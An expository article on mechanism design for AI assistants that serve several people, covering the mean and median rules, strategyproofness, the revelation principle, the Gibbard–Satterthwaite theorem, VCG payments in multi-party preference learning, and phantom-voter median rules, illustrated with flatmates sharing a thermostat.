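# Getting truthful preferences without money: mechanisms for AI assistants that serve several people

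## What does it mean to report preferences truthfully to a shared assistant?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for group decisions when each member knows something the rule-maker does not, most often what that member wants. These rules usually discourage dishonest answers by charging people for the effect their answers have on everyone else. An AI assistant that serves a household, an office or a town faces the same problem but can seldom charge anyone.

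Suppose three flatmates share an assistant that runs the heating. It asks each of them for an ideal temperature and sets the thermostat to the mean of the answers. Their true ideals are 18, 20 and 25 degrees, so honest answers give 21. The third flatmate finds 21 cold. If she says 37 while the others answer honestly, the mean rises to 25, the temperature she wants.

The flat illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The three ideals are private preferences, since each flatmate knows only her own for certain and the assistant must rely on what they tell it. The mechanism is the fixed rule that turns what people report or do into a decision, here the mean. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one person. Suppose each flatmate loses one unit for every degree between the room and her ideal. Social welfare is the sum of the utilities. At 21 degrees the flatmates lose 3, 1 and 4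 units, 8 in all. At 25 they lose 7, 5 and 0, 12 in all, because the third flatmate gains 4 units but the other two each lose 4 more.

The other flatmates can misreport too. Under the mean rule, a flatmate's best report is three times her own ideal minus the sum of the other two reports, which here is 75 minus 38, or 37. Because her best report changes whenever the others' total changes, she has no dominant strategy, meaning a choice at least as good as every other whatever the others do. If the first flatmate responds to the 37 by reporting minus 3, the room goes to 18, and the third now needs to report 58. If there is no limit on the reports, this never settles.

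Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, analyzed averaging when reports must fall on a bounded scale and everyone knows everyone's tastes. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only her own report. They proved that the equilibrium outcome is unique and that nearly everyone reports one end of the scale or the other. If the assistant accepts answers from 10 to 30, the flatmates report 10, 20 and 30, and the room sits at 20. The third flatmate is worse off than if all three had been honest. Total discomfort falls from 8 to 7, but that depends on how discomfort is counted. With squared distances, it rises from 26 to 29. If the assistant accepts answers up to 50, the reports become 10, 10 and 50, and the room sits at 23.3 degrees, although nobody's taste has changed.

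People do exaggerate under this rule, at least when they can see that it helps them. In *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) tested the mean rule on 45 students in groups of five. Each group chose a whole number from 1 to 100, and each student earned more the closer the result came to a number assigned to her. Most votes were at the extremes. On average, the results were 4.6 points from the equilibrium prediction and 8.5 points from what honest votes would have produced. The students could see one another's assigned numbers and watch the votes change live, so they knew much more than most flatmates do. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) also found equilibrium behavior under the mean rule when the equilibrium strategy was easy to identify.

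### One principal, then two

If only one flatmate lived there, she would not be tempted to misreport the temperature she likes. The assistant would have one principal, meaning one person on whose behalf it acts, and both of them would be trying to bring about what she wants. If she told it 37 degrees when she likes 25, she would get a room at 37.

Researchers model this situation as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on something only the human knows, such as how much she prefers one thing to another. The robot starts with a belief about this and revises that belief as it watches her act. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out this version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to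 learn, so nobody has to write teaching or learning into the objective. Early studies worked with about ten possible goals, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied the method to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

Even a lone principal will not always act exactly as her preferences suggest. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Making two staples would be worth 1.02 to her now, but the robot would infer a strong taste for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. Making one of each is worth only 1.00 now, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain about 4 by acting as if she were indifferent, even though she slightly prefers staples.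 Her best move depends on what the robot would conclude from it and, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes in its own formulation of the game, on what the robot already believes. But she never has a reason to leave the robot worse informed about the choice it faces.

Adding a second principal can give each one a reason to misreport her preferences. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that the game is no longer fully cooperative, because the assistant maximizes some aggregate of what its principals want while each principal maximizes her own utility. The incentive to misreport depends on whether the principals disagree, not on how many there are. In one simulation, two humans each demonstrated a path across a small grid, and a robot inferred a single set of values from both paths. The second human cared about two features of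 the grid. When the first human cared about one of the same features, the second did best by honestly demonstrating her favorite path. When the first cared only about a third feature, an approximate solver found a different path for the second human to demonstrate that served her better. This single example can't show how often misreporting helps, but it does show that it can help under a standard inference method.

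### Three ways to learn what people want

The thermostat assistant asks for a number. Assistants also learn in less direct ways, and honesty means something slightly different in each.

A stated report is the simplest case. The flatmate says "25", and the statement is true or false.

With labels and comparisons, people judge particular options. The assistant might offer 24 degrees and 30 degrees and ask which is better. A flatmate whose ideal is 25 would pick 24 if she answered truthfully. If she picks 30, an assistant that assumes discomfort grows equally in both directions will conclude that her ideal lies above 27, so she can exaggerate without stating a number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, and a rater with a stake in the model's behavior can misreport her preferences in the same way.

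The last channel is observed behavior, such as turning the dial up by hand or opening a window. Here it is less obvious what a lie would be, because nobody has asserted anything. For a setting in which people take turns choosing among options while the robot watches, Fickinger and colleagues define a person as truthful if she always picks an option that is best for her. By that standard the paperclip-maker who feigned indifference for the robot's benefit was not truthful, so the definition suits people with conflicting interests better than it suits a teacher. A second paper on demonstrations, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), describes the strategic version, in which a person acts as though she likes or dislikes something more than she does, to push the system her way. Saying 37 or ticking the wrong box has no direct effect on the person who does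 it, but a flatmate who turns the heating up to 37 to make a point has to put up with the heat.

### When honesty is the best policy

Economists call what a person privately knows about her own preferences her type. A direct mechanism asks everyone for a type and applies a rule f to the answers. Take a person whose true type is t, let t′ be some false type, and let r stand for whatever the others report. Write u(x; t) for the utility of outcome x to a person of type t. The mechanism is strategyproof if

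u(f(t, r); t) ≥ u(f(t′, r); t)

for every person, every t and t′, and every r. In words, no one can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The "whatever" covers reports that are themselves lies, so a person facing a strategyproof mechanism does not need to guess what anyone else is up to. The mean rule fails the test at t = 25, t′ = 37 and r = (18, 20).

A mechanism is approximately strategyproof if no one can gain more than a stated small amount, usually written ε, by misreporting. The inequality is the same with ε subtracted from the right-hand side. How useful this guarantee is depends on the size of ε. When the assistant accepts answers from 10 to 30, one report out of three can shift the mean by at most 6.7 degrees, so the mean rule satisfies the definition with ε = 6.7, which is too large for the guarantee to be of any use in a flat.

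Bayesian incentive compatibility weakens the requirement in another way. Honesty has to be a person's best choice only on average, given that the person expects the others to be honest and knows how likely their various types are. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, illustrates it with a mediator who helps a seller and a buyer agree on a price. The object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and either 100 or 20 to the buyer, all equally likely. The mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. A seller with value 0 who reports it honestly expects a profit of 30, because she sells at 10 half the time and at 50 half the time. If she claims 80, she sells only when the buyer's value is 100, but at a price of 90, so she expects 45 and does better by lying.

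Myerson then fixes the plan by letting the sale go through only five times in six when exactly one of the two is eager to trade, at a price that leaves the reluctant side with no gain or loss. The eager seller now expects 33.3 dollars whether she is honest or not, so honesty is a best reply, but only on average. If she learned before reporting that the buyer was eager too, she would expect 50 dollars from telling the truth and 66.7 from lying. The plan is therefore Bayesian incentive compatible but not strategyproof, and it works only if the mediator keeps each side's answer from the other. A shared assistant that lets one principal see what another has told it could break such a plan even if the rule stayed the same.

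### The revelation principle

The revelation principle limits what a designer can gain by replacing direct questions with bargaining, bidding, rounds of voting or a cleverly worded form. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) credits the first version to Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the extension to Bayesian equilibrium to several economists, including Myerson, who worked independently later in the decade. According to Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a group around Vladimir Burkov in Moscow had formulated a closely related "fair play principle" by 1969.

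The revelation principle has two versions. If everyone has a dominant strategy in some mechanism, however complicated, then some strategyproof direct mechanism produces the same outcomes. If a mechanism has a Bayesian equilibrium, then some Bayesian incentive-compatible direct mechanism produces the same outcomes when everyone is honest.

The proof starts with the original mechanism, in which a person of type t sends the message m(t). A new mechanism collects each person's reported type, works out the message she would have sent, even if it was a lie, and feeds all the messages into the old rule. If someone of type t reports t′, the new mechanism sends m(t′) on her behalf. But she could have sent m(t′) herself in the original mechanism, and she preferred m(t). As Myerson puts it, anyone with a reason to lie to this mediator would have had a reason to lie to herself. If m(t) was dominant,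 it was at least as good as m(t′) whatever the others sent, so the new mechanism is strategyproof. If m(t) was only a best reply on average, the new mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible.

The argument requires each person's message to depend on her own type alone. Novikov warns that when people know one another's tastes and tailor their messages to them, a separate proof is needed that they will report honestly to the new mechanism. The flatmates tailor their messages this way in their equilibrium under the mean rule. Simulating that equilibrium still happens to give them no reason to lie, because on the scale from 10 to 30 the simulated result is always the median of the three ideals and two fixed numbers, 16.7 and 23.3, and a median of this sort is strategyproof. The proof also assumes that sending a message, true or false, is no burden in itself. It can fail when lying is a burden,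 because a mechanism that lies for a person relieves her of it.

The principle is mainly useful to a designer for ruling out results. If no truthful direct mechanism can reach a result, no equilibrium of any other mechanism can either. In Myerson's example, when only one side is eager, a truthful plan that treats buyer and seller alike and that both would accept can produce trade at most five times in six. A more elaborate haggling procedure with the same symmetry could not do better.

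The principle establishes only that a truthful equilibrium exists, and there may be bad equilibria too. Suppose the thermostat follows the median report and all three flatmates say 30, though none of them wants the room that warm. This is also an equilibrium, because no one can move the median alone. Louis and colleagues prove that any outcome can be an equilibrium of the median rule, but they regard most of these equilibria as theoretical artifacts because a few people could break them by acting together. Bad equilibria can be a more serious problem in other mechanisms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a two-person auction with infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best that incentives permit to no gains from trade.

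People may also fail to find the truthful equilibrium. The proof compares payoffs, and it assumes that each person sees that honesty is her best choice and believes the assistant will apply the rule it announced. A flatmate who has learned to exaggerate under the mean rule may well keep exaggerating after the rule changes.

The truthful mechanism also may not be worth having. The revelation principle converts any equilibrium, good or bad, into an honest one, so if every available mechanism is poor, the truthful versions will be poor too. This is a real concern because Gibbard proved that when chance plays no part and people may have any preferences, only trivial mechanisms guarantee everyone a dominant strategy.

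## Why is honesty hard to guarantee, and what do payments do about it?

Suppose the flatmates also let the assistant order dinner. It offers curry, pizza or salad, orders the dish with the most votes and breaks ties alphabetically. The first flatmate prefers curry, then pizza, then salad. The second prefers pizza, then salad, then curry, and the third prefers salad, then pizza, then curry. If they all vote honestly, each dish gets one vote and the assistant orders curry, which the third flatmate likes least. If she votes for pizza instead, pizza wins by two votes to one and she gets her second choice.

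Counting the votes differently would not solve the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1973 and 1975, applies to any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people are free to rank them in any order, a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship, in which one person always gets her favorite of the options that can win. Gibbard's version also covers mechanisms that collect something other than rankings, so scoring the dishes out of ten or bargaining over several rounds would not help the flatmates either.

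If the assistant offered only two options, curry and pizza, a majority vote would be strategyproof, because voting for the dish you like less can only help that dish win.

### The idea of the proof

Two people and three dishes are enough to show how the proof works. Suppose a rule for Ann and Ben is strategyproof and any of the three dishes can win.

Under such a rule, if a dish wins and people then change their rankings without moving any other dish above it, it still wins. Suppose instead that Ann makes such a change and the winner switches from curry to pizza. She must have preferred curry to pizza under her old ranking, or she would have gained by submitting the new one. Pizza has not overtaken curry, so she still prefers curry under her new ranking and could get it by submitting the old one. But under a strategyproof rule, she can't gain by submitting a false ranking. So a dish wins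 whenever both people rank it first, because some pair of rankings makes it win and it still wins after both people move it to the top.

Now let Ann rank the dishes curry, pizza, salad, and let Ben rank them pizza, curry, salad. Salad cannot win, because Ben could get curry by claiming it as his favorite. So either curry or pizza wins. Suppose curry wins, and let Ben move it to the bottom of his ranking. Pizza cannot win now, or Ben would have gained by submitting this ranking instead of his original one. Salad cannot win either, because Ann could get pizza by claiming it as her favorite. So curry wins even though Ben ranks it last, and by the property above it wins whenever Ann ranks it first.

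If Ann can force curry, Ben cannot force pizza or salad, since two dishes cannot both win. By the same argument, when Ann's favorite is pizza and Ben's is salad, or the other way round, one of them must be able to force their favorite. Ben cannot, so Ann can force those dishes too, which makes her a dictator. This last step fails when there are only two dishes. The rule "curry unless both want pizza" is strategyproof, and neither of them is a dictator.

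For larger groups, *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if an option wins whenever all of the group's members rank it first. The group of everyone is decisive, and any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating this step eventually gives a decisive group of one person.

The theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie exists somewhere, but such lies may not be rare. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that if a rule for three options is not close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two options, a randomly chosen voter who submits a random false ranking gains with more than negligible probability. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the theorem also applies to any neural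 network trained to act as the voting rule if its choices involve no chance, although designers can measure how often lies succeed and train the network to make them succeed less often.

### Rules that use chance

Using chance to choose the outcome makes honesty slightly easier to guarantee. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that turn people's rankings into a probability for each option. A person's expected utility under such a rule is the average of her utilities for the options, weighted by their probabilities. The rule is strategyproof if no one can raise her expected utility by misreporting her ranking, whatever utilities underlie her true ranking.

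Gibbard gives three examples, all of which he considers unattractive. The first, called random dictatorship, is to draw one ballot at random and choose its top option. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome, so voters have no reason to fill it in dishonestly. The second is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. The third is to toss a coin to decide which of these two methods to use.

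The main theorem shows that no strategyproof rule in this class is much better, because each one amounts to a lottery over unilateral and duple rules. Under a unilateral rule, only one person's ballot has any effect. A duple rule restricts the outcome to a fixed pair of options.

Even fewer rules work if the designer also wants never to choose an option when everybody prefers another. The vote between two randomly drawn options fails this test, because everyone may like both dishes drawn from the hat less than the one left inside. Gibbard shows that with at least three options, the only truthful rules that pass are lotteries over dictatorships. If the designer also wants to treat people equally, the only rule left is random dictatorship at equal odds.

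Random dictatorship can still be wasteful, because it ignores compromises. Suppose two of the flatmates are at home. One values curry at 10, salad at 8 and pizza at 0, and the other values pizza at 10, salad at 8 and curry at 0. Drawing a name gives each 5 on average, while ordering salad would give each 8. Gibbard proves that a strategyproof rule for three or more options must be an outright dictatorship if it never produces a lottery that everyone would swap for another. Drawing a name every evening may be tolerable for dinner, since everyone gets a turn, but it is a worse way to choose a flat.

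The 1977 theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options, but flatmates choosing dinner often are. Gibbard notes that a strategyproof rule can fall outside the theorem if it lets a second person choose among the dictator's equal favorites, though this is little improvement. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties is both efficient and strategyproof.

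Asking for more than rankings does not help either. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the result to any mechanism with finitely many options, people and possible messages. If everyone always has a dominant strategy, the mechanism is again a lottery over unilateral and duple ones. Fickinger and colleagues apply this version to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations.

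### Paying for the harm done to others

All these theorems allow people to have any preferences over outcomes. Preferences are more restricted when an outcome consists of a decision and a bill for each person, because people may disagree about the decision but everyone prefers a smaller bill. Economists usually also assume quasi-linear utility, meaning that a person's utility is the value she puts on the decision minus what she pays. The lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments* explain that under this assumption the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, and that different people's utilities become comparable because they are all measured in money.

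The best-known way to use such payments is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists whose papers appeared between 1961 and 1973. Each person reports how much each option is worth to them. The mechanism then picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss that their presence causes the others.

Suppose person 1 values option A at 10, while persons 2 and 3 value option B at 6 and 3. Each values the other option at 0. If everyone reports honestly, A wins with a total of 10 against 9 for B. Without person 1, B would have won, and the others would have received a total value of 9. They now get nothing, so person 1 pays 9 and comes out 1 ahead. Neither person 2 nor person 3 changes the result, so they pay nothing.

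Person 2 might try to get B by claiming that it is worth 8 to her. B now totals 11 and wins. Without her, A would have won, and the others would have had 10 instead of 3. She pays the difference, 7, for something worth 6 to her, so she ends up 1 worse off than if she had been honest. Under the same rule without payments, the lie would gain her 6.

The argument works for any number of people and options. Write v(x) for what option x is truly worth to one person, and R(x) for the total value that everyone else reports for it. If the mechanism chooses x, her payment is

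p = max R − R(x),

where max R is the highest total the others could have had if the mechanism had considered only their reports. Her utility is therefore

v(x) − p = [v(x) + R(x)] − max R.

She cannot affect max R, which depends only on the others' reports, so she does best when the sum in the brackets is as large as possible. The mechanism chooses the option that maximizes her reported value plus R(x), which is the same sum if her report is honest. The payment makes her care about the others' reported values exactly as much as her own, so what is best for her is also best for the group as reported. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

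### Why most assistants cannot use this remedy

The simplest obstacle to using payments is that most assistants can't move money between the people they serve. A household thermostat, for example, usually has no way to charge family members, and parents are unlikely to let it charge their children.

Even where an assistant could charge people, their utility may not be linear in money. Suppose person 1 has only 5 to spend this month. If she truthfully reports that A is worth 10 to her, she wins and owes 9, which she cannot pay. She would do better to report 5 and lose. The proof fails here because it assumes that a payment of 9 offsets 9 in enjoyment, however much money a person has.

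Fickinger and colleagues, who leave money out of their own model, observe that willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when people differ in wealth, even if everyone can pay. Suppose person 1 is rich and a dollar matters half as much to her as to the other two. Her 10 dollars for A then represent the same benefit as 5 dollars would to them, but the mechanism still chooses A over B. Even with honest reports, it maximizes total willingness to pay rather than total well-being.

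Splitting person 1's 9 dollars equally between the two people who lost would give person 3 a reason to exaggerate, even though it would seem fair. If person 3 reports 3.5 instead of 3, A still wins, but person 1's payment rises to 9.5 dollars and person 3's share rises from 4.50 to 4.75. VCG payments generally do not balance within the group, so some or all of the money has to leave it. If the company behind the assistant keeps the money, it has a financial interest in disagreement among its customers.

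VCG payments also do little to prevent collusion, which flatmates can easily arrange. If persons 2 and 3 agree to report 11 each, B wins 22 to 10. Without person 2, B would still have won 11 to 10, so her report doesn't change the result and she pays nothing. The same is true of person 3. Together they gain 9 without paying anything, and person 1 loses the option she valued at 10.

Finally, some people will object to selling influence, even if the price gives everyone a reason to be honest. In the honest version of the example, persons 2 and 3 lose B and receive no compensation. That may be acceptable among companies bidding for advertising space. It is harder to defend when an assistant helps a town decide where to put a bus stop, since people usually expect an equal say in such decisions.

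### Payments in preference learning

Researchers have nevertheless built payment schemes for AI systems that learn from several parties, mostly with businesses in mind.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals of a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model, a function that scores possible responses. The company trains the model to maximize the groups' total score, minus a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

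Without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying about its preferences. Sun and colleagues prove that a group can gain by misreporting, whatever the other groups report, if it likes some responses better than others but gives all of them a positive score. For example, it can understate the score of its least favorite response, which shifts the trained model toward responses it prefers. Sun and colleagues also show that honesty is not optimal when the lowest score is zero, under a condition they argue will very likely hold.

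The remedy is a version of the VCG payment that counts the drift penalty as part of the group's welfare. It makes honesty about both size and scores a dominant strategy, and no honest group ends up worse off than if it had received nothing and paid nothing. For common forms of the penalty, any other truthful payment rule that never pays groups must charge them at least as much.

In practice, the company will measure the groups' preferences with some error. If every measured score is within ε of what the group reported, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting. With seven members and an error of 0.01, the maximum gain is 0.14, compared with a total of up to 7 if the model always gave the group its favorite response.

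Calculating the payments takes a lot of compute. To find out how much each group's presence hurts the others, the company has to train another model without that group, so ten groups require ten additional training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can reuse checkpoints from the main training run, but then it loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the additional runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the company owing money to a group.

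The researchers tested the scheme with Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and two simulated groups. In one test, one group valued harmlessness and the other valued humor. To save computation, the researchers chose the final model from a fixed set of blends. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its differences with the other group got a model that better fit its preferences. After payments were subtracted, however, honesty gave the group the best result in every reported case. Because the groups were reward models, the experiment cannot show whether real departments would understand the charges or agree to them.

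The VCG mechanism also requires the exact best outcome, which is impractical to find among all the replies a language model could write. If the system settles for a reply that is good but not the best, the guarantee of honesty can fail. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) avoids this problem with MOSAIC, a mechanism in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's answers. A language model first writes a short list of candidate replies. The mechanism then draws one at random, with higher odds for replies that advertisers value and for replies that the original chatbot would have been likely to give. These odds are exactly optimal for the short list, even if better replies exist elsewhere, so a suitable payment can make honesty a dominant strategy however short the list is.

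Soumalias and colleagues ran the mechanism 1,250 times, on 50 questions with two invented advertisers each. With 20 candidate replies, it came close to their estimate of the best possible result when the candidates came from a model that had seen short descriptions of the advertisers. They also found that no mechanism of this kind can be strategyproof, approach the best outcome and also guarantee that nobody loses by taking part. This limit matters beyond advertising. In an ordinary auction, a company that does not bid loses nothing, but here everyone shares one reply, which may harm a company that did not bid. The person who asked the question does not bid, so her interests count only through the weight that the platform gives to the original chatbot's answer.

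Both schemes ask for detailed scores, which most people could not supply. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) ask simpler questions in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*. In their main example, a grid operator pays households to shift their electricity use. Each household compares pairs of possible adjustments, and an algorithm uses the answers to estimate what each adjustment costs that household. The operator then uses these estimates to choose the adjustments and calculate VCG payments.

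Because the estimates contain errors, the mechanism is only approximately strategyproof. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons it answers, so halving that gain takes about four times as many comparisons. If the arrangement runs for T rounds, the total gain from lying grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average gain per round approaches zero as T increases.

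In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per household, Landolt and colleagues tried four ways of overstating or understating costs. The largest gain from misreporting was 0.03 dollars under VCG payments and 0.22 dollars when the operator paid households their estimated costs. However, a thousand comparisons is a lot to ask of a household. The guarantee also assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features, that honest answers follow a standard model of noisy choice, and that the operator knows how noisy they are. Quasi-linear utility is more plausible here than in most homes, because the sums are small and the households receive money.

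### What is left without money

If an assistant cannot charge its users, its designer has to either give up one of the conditions behind the impossibility theorems or accept a guarantee weaker than strategyproofness.

An assistant can look for decisions where people's preferences have a known shape. The theorems assume someone might like 18 degrees best, 25 next and 20 least. Few people feel that way about heating, and if the assistant can rule such preferences out, it can choose the median of the temperatures people request, and nobody will have a reason to lie. This will not work for dinner, where any ranking is plausible.

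Designers can also randomize the outcome and accept some loss of welfare. In RLHF with k raters, a strategyproof method may in the worst case achieve only about 1/k of the best possible welfare. Alternatively, designers can replace money with an artificial currency, tokens that people can spend only inside the mechanism. Starting everyone with the same number of tokens removes the advantage of wealth. But a token is worth only what it will buy later, so the VCG proof does not carry over directly.

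If many people use the assistant, each has little influence, and the gain from lying may become too small to bother with. Fickinger and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the best misleading demonstration for a common method of learning from demonstrations, so designers who use that method can't count on profitable lies being too hard to work out. They propose learning instead from actions that already matter to the people who take them, so that misleading the assistant means giving up something they care about, even though no money is involved.

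## When can people be asked for an ideal point without tempting them to lie?

Suppose the assistant in the flat sets the thermostat to the median of the three answers instead of the mean. The ideals are still 18, 20 and 25 degrees, so honest answers give 20. Under the mean rule, the third flatmate got her 25 degrees by saying 37, but the median is 20 whether she says 25, 37 or 100. She can move it only by answering below 20, which makes the room colder. The first flatmate can move it only by answering above 20, which makes the room warmer, and the second already has what she wants.

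The argument works for any odd number of people with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line, each person has one ideal point (her peak), and options get worse for her with distance on either side. If the median lies below a person's peak, any answer at or above the median leaves it where it is, and a lower answer can only move it further from her peak. Options can get worse faster on one side than the other, so a flatmate with a peak at 20 may mind 19 more than 25. The assistant doesn't need to know this to use the median.

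Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, trace the idea to the economist Duncan Black, who described it in 1948, and use housemates setting a thermostat as an example. With an odd number of people, the median also beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. Under single-peaked preferences, a strategyproof rule also resists manipulation by groups, so two flatmates cannot both gain by coordinating their lies, although they could under VCG payments.

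### Phantom voters

Other rules are truthful too. An assistant that always picked the lowest answer would give nobody a reason to lie. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, described the whole family. Take a rule that treats everyone alike and is efficient, meaning that it never picks an option when everyone prefers another. If n people report peaks p₁ to pₙ, the rule is strategyproof if and only if it picks

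median(p₁, …, pₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

for some fixed numbers a₁ to aₙ₋₁. Economists call these numbers phantom voters, because the rule counts them like the answers of n − 1 extra people who never change their minds.

Three flatmates need two phantoms. On a scale from 10 to 30, one phantom at each end gives the plain median, and two phantoms at 10 give the lowest answer. Suppose a landlord who wants to save gas puts both phantoms at 19, and the flatmates answer 18, 20 and 25. The median of the five numbers is 19, and no answer from the third flatmate can change that. If the flatmates wanted 20, 22 and 25, the result would be 20. The landlord has made 19 the default, and the temperature moves from it only if all three flatmates want it warmer or all three want it cooler. It then moves only as far as the answer closest to 19.

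To see where the phantoms come from, suppose a strategyproof rule picks 19 when one flatmate has asked for 25. She could have asked for 30 without changing the result. If 30 had produced a colder room, someone whose peak really was 30 would gain by saying 25. If it had produced a warmer room, some people with a peak of 25 would gain by saying 30. By the same reasoning, everyone who asked for more than the result could have said 30, and everyone who asked for less could have said 10, without changing it. So if the result is nobody's peak, the rule must also pick it when all the answers are extreme. Efficiency requires a result of 10 when all three flatmates say 10, and 30 when all three say 30. The designer can choose the result when one says 30 and the others say 10, and when two say 30 and the other says 10. Those two results are the phantoms. A designer who gives up efficiency can choose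 all four results, which makes n + 1 phantoms for n people.

Evenly spaced phantoms at 16.7 and 23.3, the two fixed numbers from the mean rule's equilibrium, bring the result closer to the mean. If the peaks are 12, 14 and 28, the mean is 18, the plain median is 14 and the median with these phantoms is 16.7. In Novikov's general recipe, the k-th phantom is the mean that would result if k people reported one end of the scale and everyone else reported the other. The same rule can split a budget between two uses, since the share going to the first use is a point on a line. If 30 percent of people want all the money to go to the first use and the rest want it all to go to the second, the rule gives the first use 30 percent. According to *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024), no other strategyproof rule for two uses is proportional in this way.

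Moulin's theorem allows people to mind missing their ideal point on one side more than on the other. If everyone minds both sides equally, Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) show in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness* that more rules give people no reason to lie, including some whose outcome jumps when reports change only slightly. Suppose a heater can't hold any temperature between 19 and 21 degrees, so the assistant rounds the median report to the nearer of the two. If the only user has an ideal of 20.2 and reports it, she gets 21. She has no reason to lie if she cares only about distance from her ideal, but if she dislikes heat enough to prefer 19 to 21, she will report 19.

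The median also has advantages when everyone is honest. In *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) require a rule to ignore changes in the most extreme answers and to choose an option that could never lose a majority vote to another, however people feel about options away from their peaks. For an odd number of people, the median is the only efficient rule that meets both requirements. An assistant that suspects typing errors or knows little about its users therefore has reason to use the median.

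### Branches, circles and nuisances

The line of options can have branches. Suppose neighbors are choosing where to put a parcel locker on a road network without loops (a tree), and each wants it near home. Elkind and colleagues report that medians with phantoms still give no one a reason to lie, given a suitable definition of a median on a tree.

Taking the median doesn't work when the options form a circle. Suppose the assistant must choose a time for the robot vacuum to run each day, and the flatmates want midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. None of these times is in the middle. Elkind and colleagues cite proofs that, for options on a circle, any strategyproof rule that uses no chance and can select every option must be a dictatorship. In practice, everyone may agree that some time, such as 3 a.m., is the worst. The assistant can then cut the clock there and take the median on the resulting line.

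Some preferences have a low point instead of a peak. For example, each flatmate may want a noisy dehumidifier as far from her own room as possible. A strategyproof rule can then choose only between the two ends of the corridor, however many places there are in between.

### Several settings at once

Suppose the assistant controls the brightness of the lights as well as the heating. The flatmates' ideals are 18 degrees with 60 percent brightness, 20 degrees with 30 percent, and 25 degrees with 40 percent. The assistant can take the median for each setting separately, which gives 20 degrees and 40 percent. A lie about either setting leaves that median unchanged or moves it further from the liar's ideal. So no one can gain by lying, as long as each person prefers a change that brings one setting closer to her ideal and the other no further from it.

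Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993) proved in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* that if preferences are single-peaked in this multidimensional sense, every strategyproof rule that can select any of the options is a generalized median voter scheme. Such a scheme decides each setting by its own median-like rule. The settings can have different phantoms, and a designer willing to treat people unequally can give some groups more say than others.

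The guarantee fails when the settings interact. A flatmate may like 22 degrees in dry air but 19 in humid air. If she expects the others to choose high humidity, she does better by asking for 19, so her best answer depends on theirs. Allowing many such tastes brings back the dictatorship result. *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* (2026) cites one such result, a 1991 theorem by the economist Lin Zhou that covers a broad class of quadratic preferences, and derives another from the shape of the set of options.

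Even without interactions, separate medians can miss changes that would make everyone better off. Suppose each of the three flatmates wants her own bedroom at 21 degrees and the other two at 18, and her discomfort is the sum of the squared differences. For each room, two of the three want 18, so the medians set every room to 18 and each flatmate has a discomfort of 9. If all three rooms were at 19, each would have a discomfort of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Other truthful rules do not help much. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) cites a result that with more than two dimensions, rules that are both efficient and strategyproof are almost dictatorial.

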